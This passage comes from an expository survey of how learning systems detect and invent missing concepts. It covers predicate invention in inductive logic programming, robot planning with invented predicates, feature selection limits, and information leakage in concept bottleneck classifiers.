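The signal doesn't identify the missing concept. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests showing the user the failure beside a similar state where the action works, then asking the user to name something present only in the second. The system would keep showing states where the action works until it was confident in the answer or the user noticed one that lacked the named concept. For the door with two keys, a user might answer "holding a key", which covers both keys. The book reports no trial of this idea.

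SkillWrapper shows such pairs to an AI model instead of a user. When Yang and colleagues gave the model all the images and asked for predicates in batches, the share of easy kitchen problems solved fell from 74 to 23 percent, and the share of hard ones from 40 to 2 percent. The drop is good evidence for using contrasting pairs, at least with AI models.

People can also explain failures in their own words. In *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a person told a robot why an action it proposed wouldn't work, for example because a plate was too large to grip. The language model GPT-4 then wrote a new predicate and a program to test it. Each simulated training run needed 17 to 55 messages from the person. On the hardest tests, which combined new objects with new goals, the robot solved 73 percent of tasks in simulation and 40 percent in the real world. In a simulated table-setting task,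 its success rate was 37 percent when it learned every predicate from scratch and 100 percent when it started with predicates from a simpler task.

The PRESCA system learns a concept that the user has named. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, tested it in a world based on Minecraft, where a user wanted the agent to avoid a storage area that PRESCA's vocabulary had no term for. The user told PRESCA that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder, a concept PRESCA already had. PRESCA found moments when the agent got the ladder, took the states just before them as likely examples of being in the storage area, and used these to choose its yes-or-no questions for the user. It needed 303 answers, or about 380 when the known concept was less directly connected to the storage area. The retrained agent then reached its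 goal and avoided the area on all ten maps. The user was simulated by a program that never made a mistake, so real users would probably need to give more answers.

In both of these systems, a person has to notice the problem. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) describes a robot that can detect it. When a person corrects the robot's movement and none of its features explains the correction, the robot asks for help with the missing feature. The person then guides the robot from states where that feature is strong to states where it is weak. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports that study participants could teach good features this way.

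However, the robot won't ask if a known feature happens to fit the correction. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system interpreting human input may settle for an explanation using concepts it already has, and suggest that it should always keep some uncertainty about what it has inferred. A more recent robot, in Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), tells people which features it is unsure about. It identifies these features by how widely they vary between demonstrations, so it can only ask about features it already measures.

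A language model can also propose the missing feature. The method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) recovered single missing features almost perfectly in simple two-dimensional worlds. In a robot-arm task that involved keeping a cup upright, it did about as well as simply prompting a language model.

All of these methods need a person or an AI model that already has the missing concept or can recognise it from examples. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* considers the harder case, where the user has never had the concept and the system would have to teach it. Its authors knew of no general method for doing this.

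## Logic learners that invent missing predicates

When the explainer lacks a concept, a person or an AI model has to supply it. Programs in inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning that produces logical rules, sometimes try to create the missing concept themselves, which researchers call predicate invention. Researchers have proved a good deal about when this can succeed, and their results help show which vocabulary gaps a program can fill alone.

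An ILP system starts with background facts, some positive examples and some negative ones. It searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, explain invention with a family. The learner knows who is whose mother and who is whose father, and has to learn "grandparent". With only those two words it needs four rules:

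- A is B's grandparent if A is C's mother and C is B's mother.
- A is B's grandparent if A is C's mother and C is B's father.
- A is B's grandparent if A is C's father and C is B's mother.
- A is B's grandparent if A is C's father and C is B's father.

Each use of a predicate in a rule is a literal. These rules have three literals each, or 12 in all. A learner that can invent a predicate, here called *inv*, needs only three rules and seven literals:

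- A is B's grandparent if A is C's *inv* and C is B's *inv*.
- A is B's *inv* if A is B's mother.
- A is B's *inv* if A is B's father.

People would call *inv* "parent". The saving grows quickly with each generation, because the first approach needs a separate rule for every sequence of mothers and fathers:

| Relation to learn | Literals without "parent" | Literals with "parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 |
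| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 |
| Great-great-grandparent | 80 | 9 |
| Ancestor ten generations back | 11,264 | 15 |

Shorter programs matter to the learner as well as the reader, since most ILP systems struggle to find long ones.

### Necessary and useful inventions

In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) distinguish two reasons for inventing a predicate. Invention is necessary if no program the learner may consider solves the problem without a new predicate. It is useful if some solution with a new predicate has fewer literals than any solution without one. "Parent" is useful but not necessary, because the four longer rules also work.

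Necessity in this sense depends on the learner's settings. If the learner may use at most three rules, it can't use the four-rule solution, so "parent" becomes necessary even though the family hasn't changed.

An older question is whether any finite set of rules can produce exactly the complete, possibly infinite, set of true facts. Stahl (1993), in *Predicate Invention in ILP*, considers the complete set because a finite set of examples never forces a learner to invent a predicate. The list of positive examples is already a correct theory of them. For example, a learner could "define" grandparent by listing the forty pairs it has seen, which would fit the data but be useless for the next family.

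By this standard, "parent" cannot be necessary. Replacing *inv* with its definition wherever it occurs, a procedure called unfolding, gives back the original four rules. Unfolding removes any new predicate whose definition doesn't refer back to itself, so only a recursive predicate can be necessary. "Ancestor" is recursive, since A is B's ancestor if A is B's parent or the parent of some C who is B's ancestor. Unfolding it only produces another "ancestor" one generation further on.

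Stahl (1994), in *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*, gives multiplication as an example where a learner must invent a predicate. The learner has facts about products, along with zero and the successor function, which turns each number into the next. No finite set of rules using only these terms and "multiply" produces the right facts. Once the learner invents "add", it can define multiplication as repeated addition.

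### Can a learner know that a word is missing?

Stahl's overview proves that no program can always determine whether an infinite set of facts has a finite theory in a given vocabulary, even when another program can list the facts one by one. The proof applies Rice's theorem: no method can always decide, from a program that lists a set, whether the set has a particular property, unless every set that a program can list has the property or none does. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, restate the result with the added condition that the set contains everything that follows from it.

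A week of unsuccessful search therefore doesn't show whether a learner lacks a predicate or needs more time. A learner can settle this only if it has a finite number of possible theories. It can then try them all, and if none fits, its language is inadequate. The explainer's elimination test can work because its list of concepts to rule out is finite.

In 1952, the logician Stephen Kleene published a theorem showing that if a program can list a set of facts, then finitely many formulas can produce that set, provided they may use additional predicates. His proof constructs these predicates, but it adds them whether or not they are needed, and Stahl says it gives no practical method. The right new predicates will always let a learner working in full first-order logic succeed, but the learner has no general way to tell when to start inventing them.

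In more restricted languages, inventing predicates may not help at all. Stahl proved this in a 1994 paper for languages without function symbols. Function symbols build new things from old ones, as "successor" builds 4 from 3, so a language without them can refer only to a fixed set of things. Among twenty people, for example, no line of descent has more than 19 steps, so a learner can define "male ancestor" without the predicate "ancestor" by writing one rule for each possible number of steps. If a learner fails even with such lists of rules, new predicates won't help. But the lists may fail for a larger family, and Stahl notes that a definition meant for any number of people may need a recursive "ancestor".

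The grammar can be at fault instead of the vocabulary, as in one of the restricted languages, where a rule may mention only the people named in its conclusion. A rule for "A is B's grandparent" therefore can't mention C, the person in between, and inventing a predicate doesn't change that. Stahl (1995) returns to the restricted languages in *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP* and also investigates when a learner can decide whether changing its language would help.

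### How programs invent a predicate

Cropper and Dumančić list three difficulties in building such a program: deciding when to invent a predicate, how to construct it (including how many things it should relate), and when to keep it. Most early attempts at predicate invention failed, and most ILP systems still didn't support it when Cropper and Dumančić were writing.

CIGOL, a system from 1988, simplifies rules it already has through inverse resolution. Resolution is a deduction step that combines two rules by cancelling a condition in one against the conclusion of the other. Inverse resolution starts from the combined rules and works back to shorter ones that could have produced them. For example, two of the grandparent rules are identical except that one begins with "A is C's mother" and the other with "A is C's father". The general method keeps the shared part, puts a new predicate in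 place of the condition that differs, and makes "mother" and "father" two ways of satisfying it. CIGOL uses a restricted version of this step whenever doing so makes the whole collection of rules smaller. The step rewrites the rules without changing what they imply, although later learning can build on the new predicate.

Other early systems invent a predicate only when something suggests that one is missing. MENDEL does so when its theory grows past a fixed size, and keeps the new predicate only if its definition is recursive. SIERES does so when no existing predicate completes the rule it is working on. It then has to learn a definition for the new predicate, which may require another new predicate, and Stahl warns that this chain may never end.

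MOBAL's approach is the closest to what a person might do with an unreliable robot. MOBAL keeps a list of exceptions to each rule and looks for a known predicate that separates them from the cases where the rule works. If there isn't one, it creates a new concept and tries to learn a definition from the exceptions and successes. If that fails, it waits for more exceptions. It keeps a new concept only if the concept is useful in enough other rules.

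Metagol relies on user-supplied templates called metarules. In one template, a relation links A to B if a second relation links A to C and a third links C to B. Metagol fills in these relations with known predicates or new ones. Cropper and Dumančić show it learning "even number" by inventing "odd number", the idea that Utgoff and Mitchell's integration program lacked. Zero is even, a number is even if the one before it is odd, and a number is odd if the one before it is even.

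Even numbers can be defined without "odd", by the rule that a number is even if the number two below it is even. That version has five literals and the one with "odd" has seven, so by Cropper and Morel's definitions inventing "odd" is neither necessary nor useful. Metagol presumably invents it because its templates don't allow a rule with three conditions. An invented predicate can therefore reflect the learner's restrictions as much as the subject it is learning about. A greater risk is that with too few templates, Metagol can't find any solution.

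### What POPPI's experiments measured

Cropper and Morel's system, POPPI, needs no templates. It extends POPPER, an earlier system that generates a program, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to narrow the search. If the program misses a positive example, POPPER rules out every more specific version, which would miss it too. If the program accepts a negative example, POPPER rules out every more general version. POPPI does the same but can also put new predicates in its programs, and it infers how many things each new predicate relates and their types.

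In the first experiment, a robot on a 100-by-100 grid had to learn to move right a certain number of times, from 4 to 24, given only the predicate "move right one cell". To move 16 cells, POPPER needs a single rule with 17 literals. POPPI can do it with 10 by inventing a predicate for moving four cells and using it four times. Metagol, run without recursive templates, did best. It invented a two-cell move, used that to build a four-cell move, and so on, reaching 16 cells with four rules. The second experiment, in which the systems learned to pick out the item at a given position in a list, gave similar results.

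Cropper and Morel conclude that invention is extremely beneficial when it is useful, but their settings exaggerate the benefit. They allowed at most five conditions in a rule, so POPPER could not express a move of eight cells or more, and invention was necessary for those tasks by their own definition. When POPPER found no solution, they recorded its learning time as the two-minute maximum. They add that POPPER also found no solution in time when they raised the limit to 24 conditions.

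The third experiment tested whether the ability to invent predicates hurts performance on tasks that don't need it. POPPI averaged at least 98 percent accuracy on each of ten programming puzzles, such as finding a duplicate in a list. POPPER did slightly better on the duplicate puzzle (99 percent against 98) and about as well on the rest. Metagol scored 50 percent on seven of the ten, no better than guessing.

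The paper's table of learning times contradicts its claim that POPPER was faster on every puzzle by a factor of less than two. POPPI was slightly faster at learning to check whether a list is sorted (32 seconds against 35), but took more than three times as long to learn to check whether an item is in a list (0.7 seconds against 0.2). The largest absolute difference was on the duplicates puzzle, which took POPPI 91 seconds and POPPER 48. Searching for new words therefore takes extra time, but a moderate amount on puzzles of this size.

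### Why a defined predicate cannot separate aliased states

All of the ILP systems above define new predicates in terms of old ones, which strictly limits the gaps they can repair.

Suppose two states contain the same objects, and every old predicate has the same value in both, whichever objects it is applied to. Then every predicate defined from the old ones also has the same value in both states. The proof has three steps:

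1. A definition without recursion combines old facts with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every". The result depends only on the values of the old facts and on which objects exist. These are the same in both states, so the result is the same.
2. A recursive definition can be worked out in rounds. At the start, the new predicate is true of nothing. Each round applies the rules to the old facts and to whatever the previous round produced. The two states agree at the start, and if they agree after one round they agree after the next, so they always agree.
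3. If a definition uses earlier inventions, the first two steps show that the states agree on those as well. The earlier inventions can then count as old predicates, and the same argument applies again.

By inventing predicates, a learner can describe the stairwell light, which is on when an odd number of its six switches are up, in 10 rules instead of 32 separate cases. It could invent a predicate for "an odd number of the first two switches are up", then one for the first three, and so on up to six. Each predicate needs two rules: the count is odd if the previous count was odd and the next switch is down, or if the previous count was even and the next switch is up. With ten switches, the learner would need 18 rules instead of 512 cases.

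By contrast, a learner restricted to the household's recorded facts will never invent "sticky" or a word for the direction of the mug's handle. Predicate invention can supply a missing short description, but it can't fix aliasing.

Kleene's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it guarantees a finite theory of facts already stated in the old vocabulary and adds no new facts. MOBAL's list of exceptions doesn't solve the problem either. The list can include the three mornings on which the robot failed to pick up the mug, but a rule that predicts the fourth has to use something that was recorded.

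### ILP in 2025 and 2026

ILP systems increasingly use outside tools to help invent predicates. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) combines the ILP system PyGol with Z3, a solver that can handle numbers. In one set of tasks, influence spreads through a network, and whether a node becomes active may depend on the score of another node two links away. PyGol invents a predicate for "two links away", and Z3 finds how high the score must be. Without invention, the learner failed on all but the simplest task. With invention but no solver, it found the right pattern of links but predicted poorly because it couldn't adjust the score threshold.

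According to the paper, the pattern can't be expressed without the new predicate. That can be true only under the limits on PyGol's rules. The predicate, "two links away", isn't recursive, so without those limits a rule could use its definition instead.

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose predicates. It first checks whether the supplied vocabulary is adequate by running a quick search for rules on a small sample. If every search ends with a rule that fits only the example it started from, ADVENT treats this as a sign that a predicate is missing. It then gives a language model some examples and prompts it to write new predicates as short programs. ADVENT runs these in the logic programming language Prolog on positive and negative examples, and the model uses the results to revise its proposals.

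Yu and colleagues tested ADVENT on nine kinds of poker hand. They disguised hands as trains and cards as carriages so that the models couldn't rely on knowing poker. When they asked a model what the data represented, it identified a well-known puzzle about trains. (An attempt at a plainer disguise failed. With the labels X₁ and X₂ in place of suit and rank, the model recognised poker immediately.)

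| Method, with cards in no fixed order | Correct rules learned |
|---|---|
| ILP alone | 0 of 9 hands |
| Language model proposes predicates, no checking | 58% of trials |
| Language model criticises its own proposals | 73% |
| Prolog checks the proposals | 80% |
| Prolog checks, but no reuse of earlier inventions | 67% |

The percentages are averages over seven language models. Checking helped weaker models most, and one of them improved from 31 to 93 percent. Reusing earlier inventions helped with poker hands that combine simpler ones. For a straight flush, success rose from 63 to 94 percent because the model already had predicates for a straight and a flush. For a flush alone, success fell from 100 to 91 percent, which Yu and colleagues attribute to distraction by irrelevant predicates.

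The new predicates used arithmetic and a way of saying that two cards are different, both of which the supplied vocabulary lacked. Yu and colleagues call these gaps fundamentally inaccessible to a search that only rearranges symbols. But the original terms recorded the suit and rank of every card, so no two different hands had the same description. A learner could even have defined a pair with 78 rules, one for each combination such as the five of hearts with the five of spades (six pairs of suits for each of 13 ranks). ADVENT therefore found short descriptions for distinctions that were already recorded, and the experiment doesn't show that a language model can recover a fact that nobody recorded. The experiment also covers only one subject, and the paper gives no error rate for the initial check that a predicate is missing.

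In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of automated science, King (2026) writes that it is still unresolved how a machine can transform its own language and invent concepts that its designers never specified.

### Robots that define predicates from raw measurements

A learner can overcome the limit on defined predicates if it has information more detailed than the old vocabulary. Robots usually do, since their descriptions are all based on measurements or camera images.

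In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated robot only the predicates needed to state its goals. For stacking blocks, these were "on" and "on the table". The robot also had numerical features of each object, such as its position, and between 50 and 200 demonstrations of solved tasks. The system generated 200 candidate predicates, starting with the simplest. Some tested whether a single number was above or below a threshold. Others were negations, or statements about every object of some type. The system then added candidates one at a time, choosing the one that most reduced the estimated planning time.

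The estimate includes a test for missing conditions. The system makes plans with its current predicates and compares their length with the demonstrations. A much shorter plan suggests a missing condition, because the demonstrators were close to optimal and would probably have used that plan if it worked. With only the goal predicates, the robot plans to stack a block without picking it up. After the system adds a predicate that amounts to "holding", the robot plans to pick the block up, but ignores another block on top of it. The system adds "nothing above", and the robot then plans to hold two blocks at once. Planning succeeds after the system adds "hand empty".

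Silver and colleagues tested the learned predicates on 50 new tasks in each of four settings, with ten seconds to solve each task, and repeated the whole experiment ten times:

| Setting | Goal predicates only | Invented predicates | Predicates written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks along a line | 39.6% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Stacking blocks | 3.2% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Washing, drying and painting objects | 0% | 100% | 99.6% |
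| Assembling parts with tools | 0% | 96.8% | 100% |

The stacking result stays closer to the old vocabulary than it appears to. "On" and "on the table" already determine whether a block has anything above it. They also determine whether the robot is holding it, since a held block is presumably neither on the table nor on another block. The planner still needed new terms for these conditions because its action descriptions could only list facts and couldn't express "no block is on this one".

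Moving blocks along a line is a better test. The only goal predicate, "covers", is true when a block covers a target. If a block covers no target, the predicate is false whether the block is on the table or in the robot's hand. Here the system used the raw measurements to resolve this aliasing by inventing an equivalent of "held", which could not have been defined from "covers".

In the same setting, the system also invented "this block is on no target" and "this target is clear", both defined from "covers". They add no information, but they keep the planner from moving blocks that are already in place or leaving blocks on targets meant for others. Planning with the invented predicates was about 7.5 times faster than with the handwritten ones.

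Silver and colleagues also tried choosing predicates by how well they predicted the next description. This method picked good predicates but too few. In the stacking task, adding "holding" to the goal predicates was enough to predict every step in the demonstrations, so the method stopped before adding the other predicates that make planning fast. A vocabulary can therefore predict well and still lack words that an agent needs to plan quickly.

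The tools setting had physical constraints that the system's grammar couldn't express, so some conditions stayed missing. When one plan was impossible, the robot tried another. When the researchers let it try only its first plan, its success rate fell from 96.8 to 42.8 percent. An agent can perform well with an incomplete vocabulary if it can check its plans and start again. Anyone judging the vocabulary by the success rate alone would probably not notice that conditions were missing.

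Later systems can also use images. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) distinguishes between predicates computed from listed features of objects and those computed from images. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) combines logical definitions with neural networks and invents predicates while the robot is learning. Across five simulated robot settings, it needed less experience and handled unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives tested, which included a method that invents purely symbolic predicates.

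The systems also differ in where their candidate predicates come from. Like SkillWrapper, *ExoPredicator* (2025) uses a vision-language model to propose concepts from a recording of the robot. It then turns them into code and keeps the set that best helps a planner reproduce successful demonstrations. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) argues that a list of candidates prepared in advance limits what a robot can learn in complicated settings, so its system trains neural networks to serve as the predicates instead.

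The proof above still applies, with pixels or measurements in place of the old predicates. If a full mug and an empty one look identical in the camera's picture, no predicate computed from that picture can distinguish them, so the robot has to lift them or use another sensor.

### Do people understand invented predicates?

A learner usually gives an invented predicate a label like *inv* or P3, and a person has to work out what the predicate means. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) observes that without a proper name, a predicate's purpose and other possible uses are hard to see. In Silver and colleagues' paper, the system only numbered the predicates, and the researchers interpreted them as meaning things like "holding" and "nothing above".

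Stahl's overview reported that nobody could properly measure how understandable a set of rules was, and that most systems aimed for shorter theories instead. Length is a poor substitute for such a measure. Metagol's four rules for moving right 16 times have 12 literals, five fewer than the single long rule, but to find out how far the robot goes, a reader has to follow three invented predicates and double the distance at each level. With the long rule, the reader only has to count 16 identical steps, which is tedious but hard to misunderstand.

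According to Cropper and Dumančić, ILP researchers later adopted a stricter standard from the AI pioneer Donald Michie, which requires that people perform a task measurably better after seeing the learned rules. Yu and colleagues describe ADVENT's rules as interpretable because the language model gives its predicates meaningful names, but they did not test this on people.

Even a good name for an invented predicate can mislead. The model invented "has consecutive ranks", which requires the highest card to be exactly four above the lowest, with no rank repeated. The data count an ace as 1, so ten, jack, queen, king and ace fail the test, though poker players would call them consecutive. The ILP system had to add a separate rule for that hand.

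The learned rule for "one pair" accepts any hand with two cards of the same rank, which includes a full house. The negative examples came only from lower-ranked hands, so none of them contradicted the rule. Both words fit poorly, but a reader who saw the definition of *inv* would at least have had a reason to check.

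## Classifiers limited to features people chose

The proof that a defined predicate cannot separate aliased states has a counterpart for classifiers, which sort things such as photographs into categories. People often choose the features in advance, and the classifier must decide from those alone.

Suppose a program computes a bird's features from a photograph and from nothing else. Any rule that names the species from the features also works on photographs, because the program can compute the features first and then apply the rule. The best rule for photographs is therefore at least as good as the best rule for features. Choosing features can raise the lowest achievable error or leave it unchanged, but it cannot reduce it. Information theory has a matching result, the data processing inequality:

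I(outcome; features) ≤ I(outcome; raw data)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Selecting features can still help in practice, because classifiers learn from limited data and rarely reach the lowest achievable error. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes studies of gene activity with 6,000 to 60,000 measurements per patient and usually fewer than 100 patients. With so few patients, some measurements will match the disease by chance, and using fewer measurements leaves fewer of these chance matches to mislead the classifier.

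### Useless alone, decisive together

A common shortcut is to score each feature on its own and keep the best ones. Guyon and Elisseeff show how this can fail with an example based on exclusive-or, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They place four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with each pair of opposite corners forming one class. Neither coordinate separates the classes on its own, but the two together do.

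Suppose a stairwell light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one leaves the chance that the light is on at 50 percent, but knowing both tells you whether it is on. If there are six such switches, and flipping any one of them turns the light on or off, even knowing five positions leaves the chance at 50 percent. Anyone who tested the switches in groups of up to five would conclude that they had nothing to do with the light.

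Forward selection, a more careful method, adds one feature at a time, always the one that helps most alongside those already chosen. The system that Silver and colleagues used to invent predicates works the same way. But suppose the two-switch stairwell also has a poor light sensor that is right 60 percent of the time. Forward selection picks the sensor first, because either switch alone is right only 50 percent of the time. Adding one switch to the sensor doesn't improve accuracy, so its best pair is 60 percent accurate, while the two switches together would be 100 percent accurate. Backward elimination, which starts with every feature and repeatedly drops the least useful one, would find the two switches.

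Neither method works every time. In *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) prove that sets of measurements can be ranked by error in any order, provided that adding a measurement to a set never raises the lowest achievable error. This holds even when all the measurements follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The best pair can therefore consist of the two measurements that are worst individually. They conclude that no known step-by-step method is sure to find the best set of a given size unless it checks every set. Checking every set is rarely possible. A list of 112 features, the number in a standard collection of bird photographs, has about 5 × 10³³ subsets.

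The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are. Guyon and Elisseeff still recommend ranking features individually to get a baseline. In a vocabulary, too, the value of a term depends on the other terms. A developer who tries one new term, sees no improvement and discards it may lose a term that would have been useful in combination with another.

### The ugly duckling theorem

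Checking whether a vocabulary groups similar situations together may not reveal a missing term, because similarity also depends on the choice of terms. Satosi Watanabe showed this dependence in the 1960s with his "theorem of the ugly duckling."

A language that can distinguish an ugly duckling and two swans from one another can pick out every possible group of these birds by combining its terms with "and", "or" and "not". That makes eight predicates, if predicates that apply to the same birds count as one. The two swans share two of these predicates, one that applies only to them and one that applies to all three birds. The duckling and either swan also share two, one that applies only to that pair and the one that applies to all three. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. If similarity is the number of shared predicates, all pairs of distinct objects are equally similar.

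In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson calls this conclusion "barely believable" and looks for the faulty assumption. One candidate is that every predicate stands for a real property, but Blumson argues that many stricter accounts of properties lead to the same result. Blumson prefers to weight shared properties by how natural or important they are. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proves a general theorem that also covers "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

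A fixed vocabulary is a crude weighting of this kind because it gives no weight to terms outside the list. Finding a missing concept by comparing similarities requires a different weighting, which can't be derived from logic alone.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that has to base its predictions on a list of named concepts. Its first part takes a photograph and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "black wings". Its second part, usually a weighted sum, predicts the category from these scores alone. Researchers introduced the design under this name in 2020. Users can see which concepts led to a prediction, and can correct a wrong score to improve the prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who enters that an X-ray shows bone spurs before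 the model makes its prediction.

The design assumes that the concepts capture everything in the photograph relevant to the category. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts C are known, the photograph X adds almost no information about the category Y. Real concept lists seldom meet this condition, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need.

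To measure how much an incomplete list reduces accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 concepts for the standard bird photographs, which cover 200 species. A bottleneck restricted to those 22 identified the right species 47.6 percent of the time. A model with the same concepts and 500 additional unnamed units did so 73.3 percent of the time.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, report a more extreme case. A set of photographs called PartImageNet has 158 categories but only 40 concepts, which describe coarse parts that many categories share. The researchers compared "hard" bottlenecks, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept, with "soft" ones, which pass on exact scores or several numbers per concept:

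| Basis for predicting the category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept values | About 12% |
| Hard bottlenecks | 9–10% |
| Soft bottlenecks | 71–75% |
| Ordinary classifier without named concepts | 77% |

All the bottlenecks recognised the concepts with at least 98 percent accuracy, so mistakes about the concepts do not explain the differences. The hard bottlenecks come close to the accuracy that the true concepts allow. Their developers can see that the vocabulary is inadequate, because an ordinary classifier is about eight times as accurate on the same photographs. Completeness scores quantify this kind of comparison. The soft bottlenecks nearly match the ordinary classifier, so a developer who looked only at their accuracy would think that 40 concepts were enough.

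### How a named score carries other information

The extra accuracy of the soft bottlenecks comes from leakage, in which the scores for a named concept also carry other information about the category. Suppose a model gives "has a tail" a score of 0.93 for most dogs and 0.97 for most foxes. Both scores count as a correct yes in a test of concept accuracy, but the second part of the model can learn to use the difference to tell dogs from foxes. Even when scores are rounded to two decimal places, 50 of them, from 0.51 to 1.00, mean yes.

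A concept leaks when its value depends on more than its label describes. If the concept "has a tail" leaks, a user who changes its value from 0.93 to 1 to confirm that a dog has a tail may also push the model towards "fox".

Researchers described leakage in 2021, and others introduced hard bottlenecks in 2022. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the choice of concepts sets a basic limit on how far a model can be both accurate and interpretable.

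A score can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines this in the standard bird photographs. Online workers labelled each photograph separately, but most researchers train on a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concepts, even if the bird's legs are out of sight. The two sets of labels agree in only about 82 percent of cases, yet common bottleneck models match the majority labels about 95 percent of the time. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model can do this only by recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts, including those that the photograph does not show.

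They then built a model that computes each score from one small patch of the photograph, so they could trace every score to the patch it came from. After training on the majority labels, the model mostly used the bird's head to score concepts about its body, wings and tail, because heads are good clues to species. A user would see a statement about a wing that the model had based on a head. The model did this much less when trained on the labels for individual photographs.

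Saralajew and colleagues tested a different model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers, by blurring the part of the bird that a concept described. The blurring changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases, so the model's decision depended on that part. But the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The audit also roughly measured how well the concepts alone identify birds. Classifiers given only the workers' labels for each photograph named at most 37.5 percent of the birds correctly, while published bottleneck models often exceed 70 percent. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5 percent as a strict limit, because only one worker labeled each photograph and the labels contain mistakes.

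### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as a model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. For the most accurate soft bottleneck on PartImageNet, leakage is about 63 percentage points, assuming the true concepts allow an accuracy of about 12 percent at best.

Alshami and colleagues use mutual information instead. For each concept, they calculate how much more the model's value reveals about the category than the true value does, and average the results. They suggest that the soft models' near-perfect concept accuracy limits their leakage, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus of 63 points. One possible explanation is that they score each concept separately, so they can miss information that several values carry only in combination, as in exclusive-or.

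A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a similar measure gave 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for another design. The second model had almost no leakage because it predicted the category directly from the image, without using its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by retraining each model after giving every photograph the concept labels of a different photograph. The labels then carry no information about the picture, so a model that still predicts categories well must be getting the information elsewhere. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" bottleneck, which learns its concepts without human annotations, leaked strongly.

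### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because without leakage, a model with an incomplete list of concepts is too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage is "benign" if it supplies the information that the concepts lack and leaves each concept's information in a part of the model that users can correct.

The main evidence is the bird model with 500 unnamed units, which Espinosa Zarlenga trained with an extra penalty for errors that remained when all its named concepts had their true values. It recognised the 22 concepts about as well as the model without leakage, and correcting its values for those concepts improved its predictions. The two models also relied on similar concepts. Of the five units with the greatest weight for each species, they shared 4.3 on average, compared with 2.0 without the extra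 penalty.

This is good evidence that a leaking model can still make proper use of its named concepts, but its explanations remain partial. The additional 26 points of accuracy depend on unnamed units, so a user who asks how the model distinguished two similar gulls may find no answer among the 22 names. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. Separate unnamed units at least make gaps easier to find than extra information hidden in the named scores, because developers can switch the units off and measure how much accuracy drops.

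### A traveller without a word for depth

A drop in accuracy can show that a bottleneck lacks a concept, but not how that concept relates to the others. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more specific sign of a missing concept.

They imagine a traveller who believes the world is flat and describes each place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. Without a word for depth, the traveller cannot explain why both distances are shrinking when one used to grow as the other shrank.

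The test for this situation uses two known concepts and one hidden one. Each pair gets a plus sign if the two tend to rise and fall together, and a minus sign if one tends to rise as the other falls. The triplet is "frustrated" if the product of the three signs is negative. Physicists use the same word for magnetic materials in which three neighbouring atoms cannot all line up as their interactions require.

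| Known concepts with each other | Hidden with first | Hidden with second | Frustrated? | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | No | |
| + | − | − | No | |
| − | + | − | No | |
| − | − | − | Yes | Distances to the two poles; depth |
| − | + | + | Yes | Positive and negative sentiment; intensity |
| + | + | − | Yes | White upperparts and gull-like shape; solid wing pattern |

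Frustration is better understood as a hint that the relation between two known concepts may depend on something else. Parisini and colleagues call it a contradiction, which is too strong. For example, the hours a person spends on sleep, work and leisure are all negatively related, since more of one leaves less for the others, and nobody needs a new concept to explain that.

### Weighting similarity by the task

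A truly hidden concept has no labels, so the method has to look for it inside a neural network. The network turns each input into a long list of numbers called activations, which define a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Parisini and colleagues get the directions of the known concepts by training a bottleneck. They get candidates for hidden concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of unnamed features from the activations.

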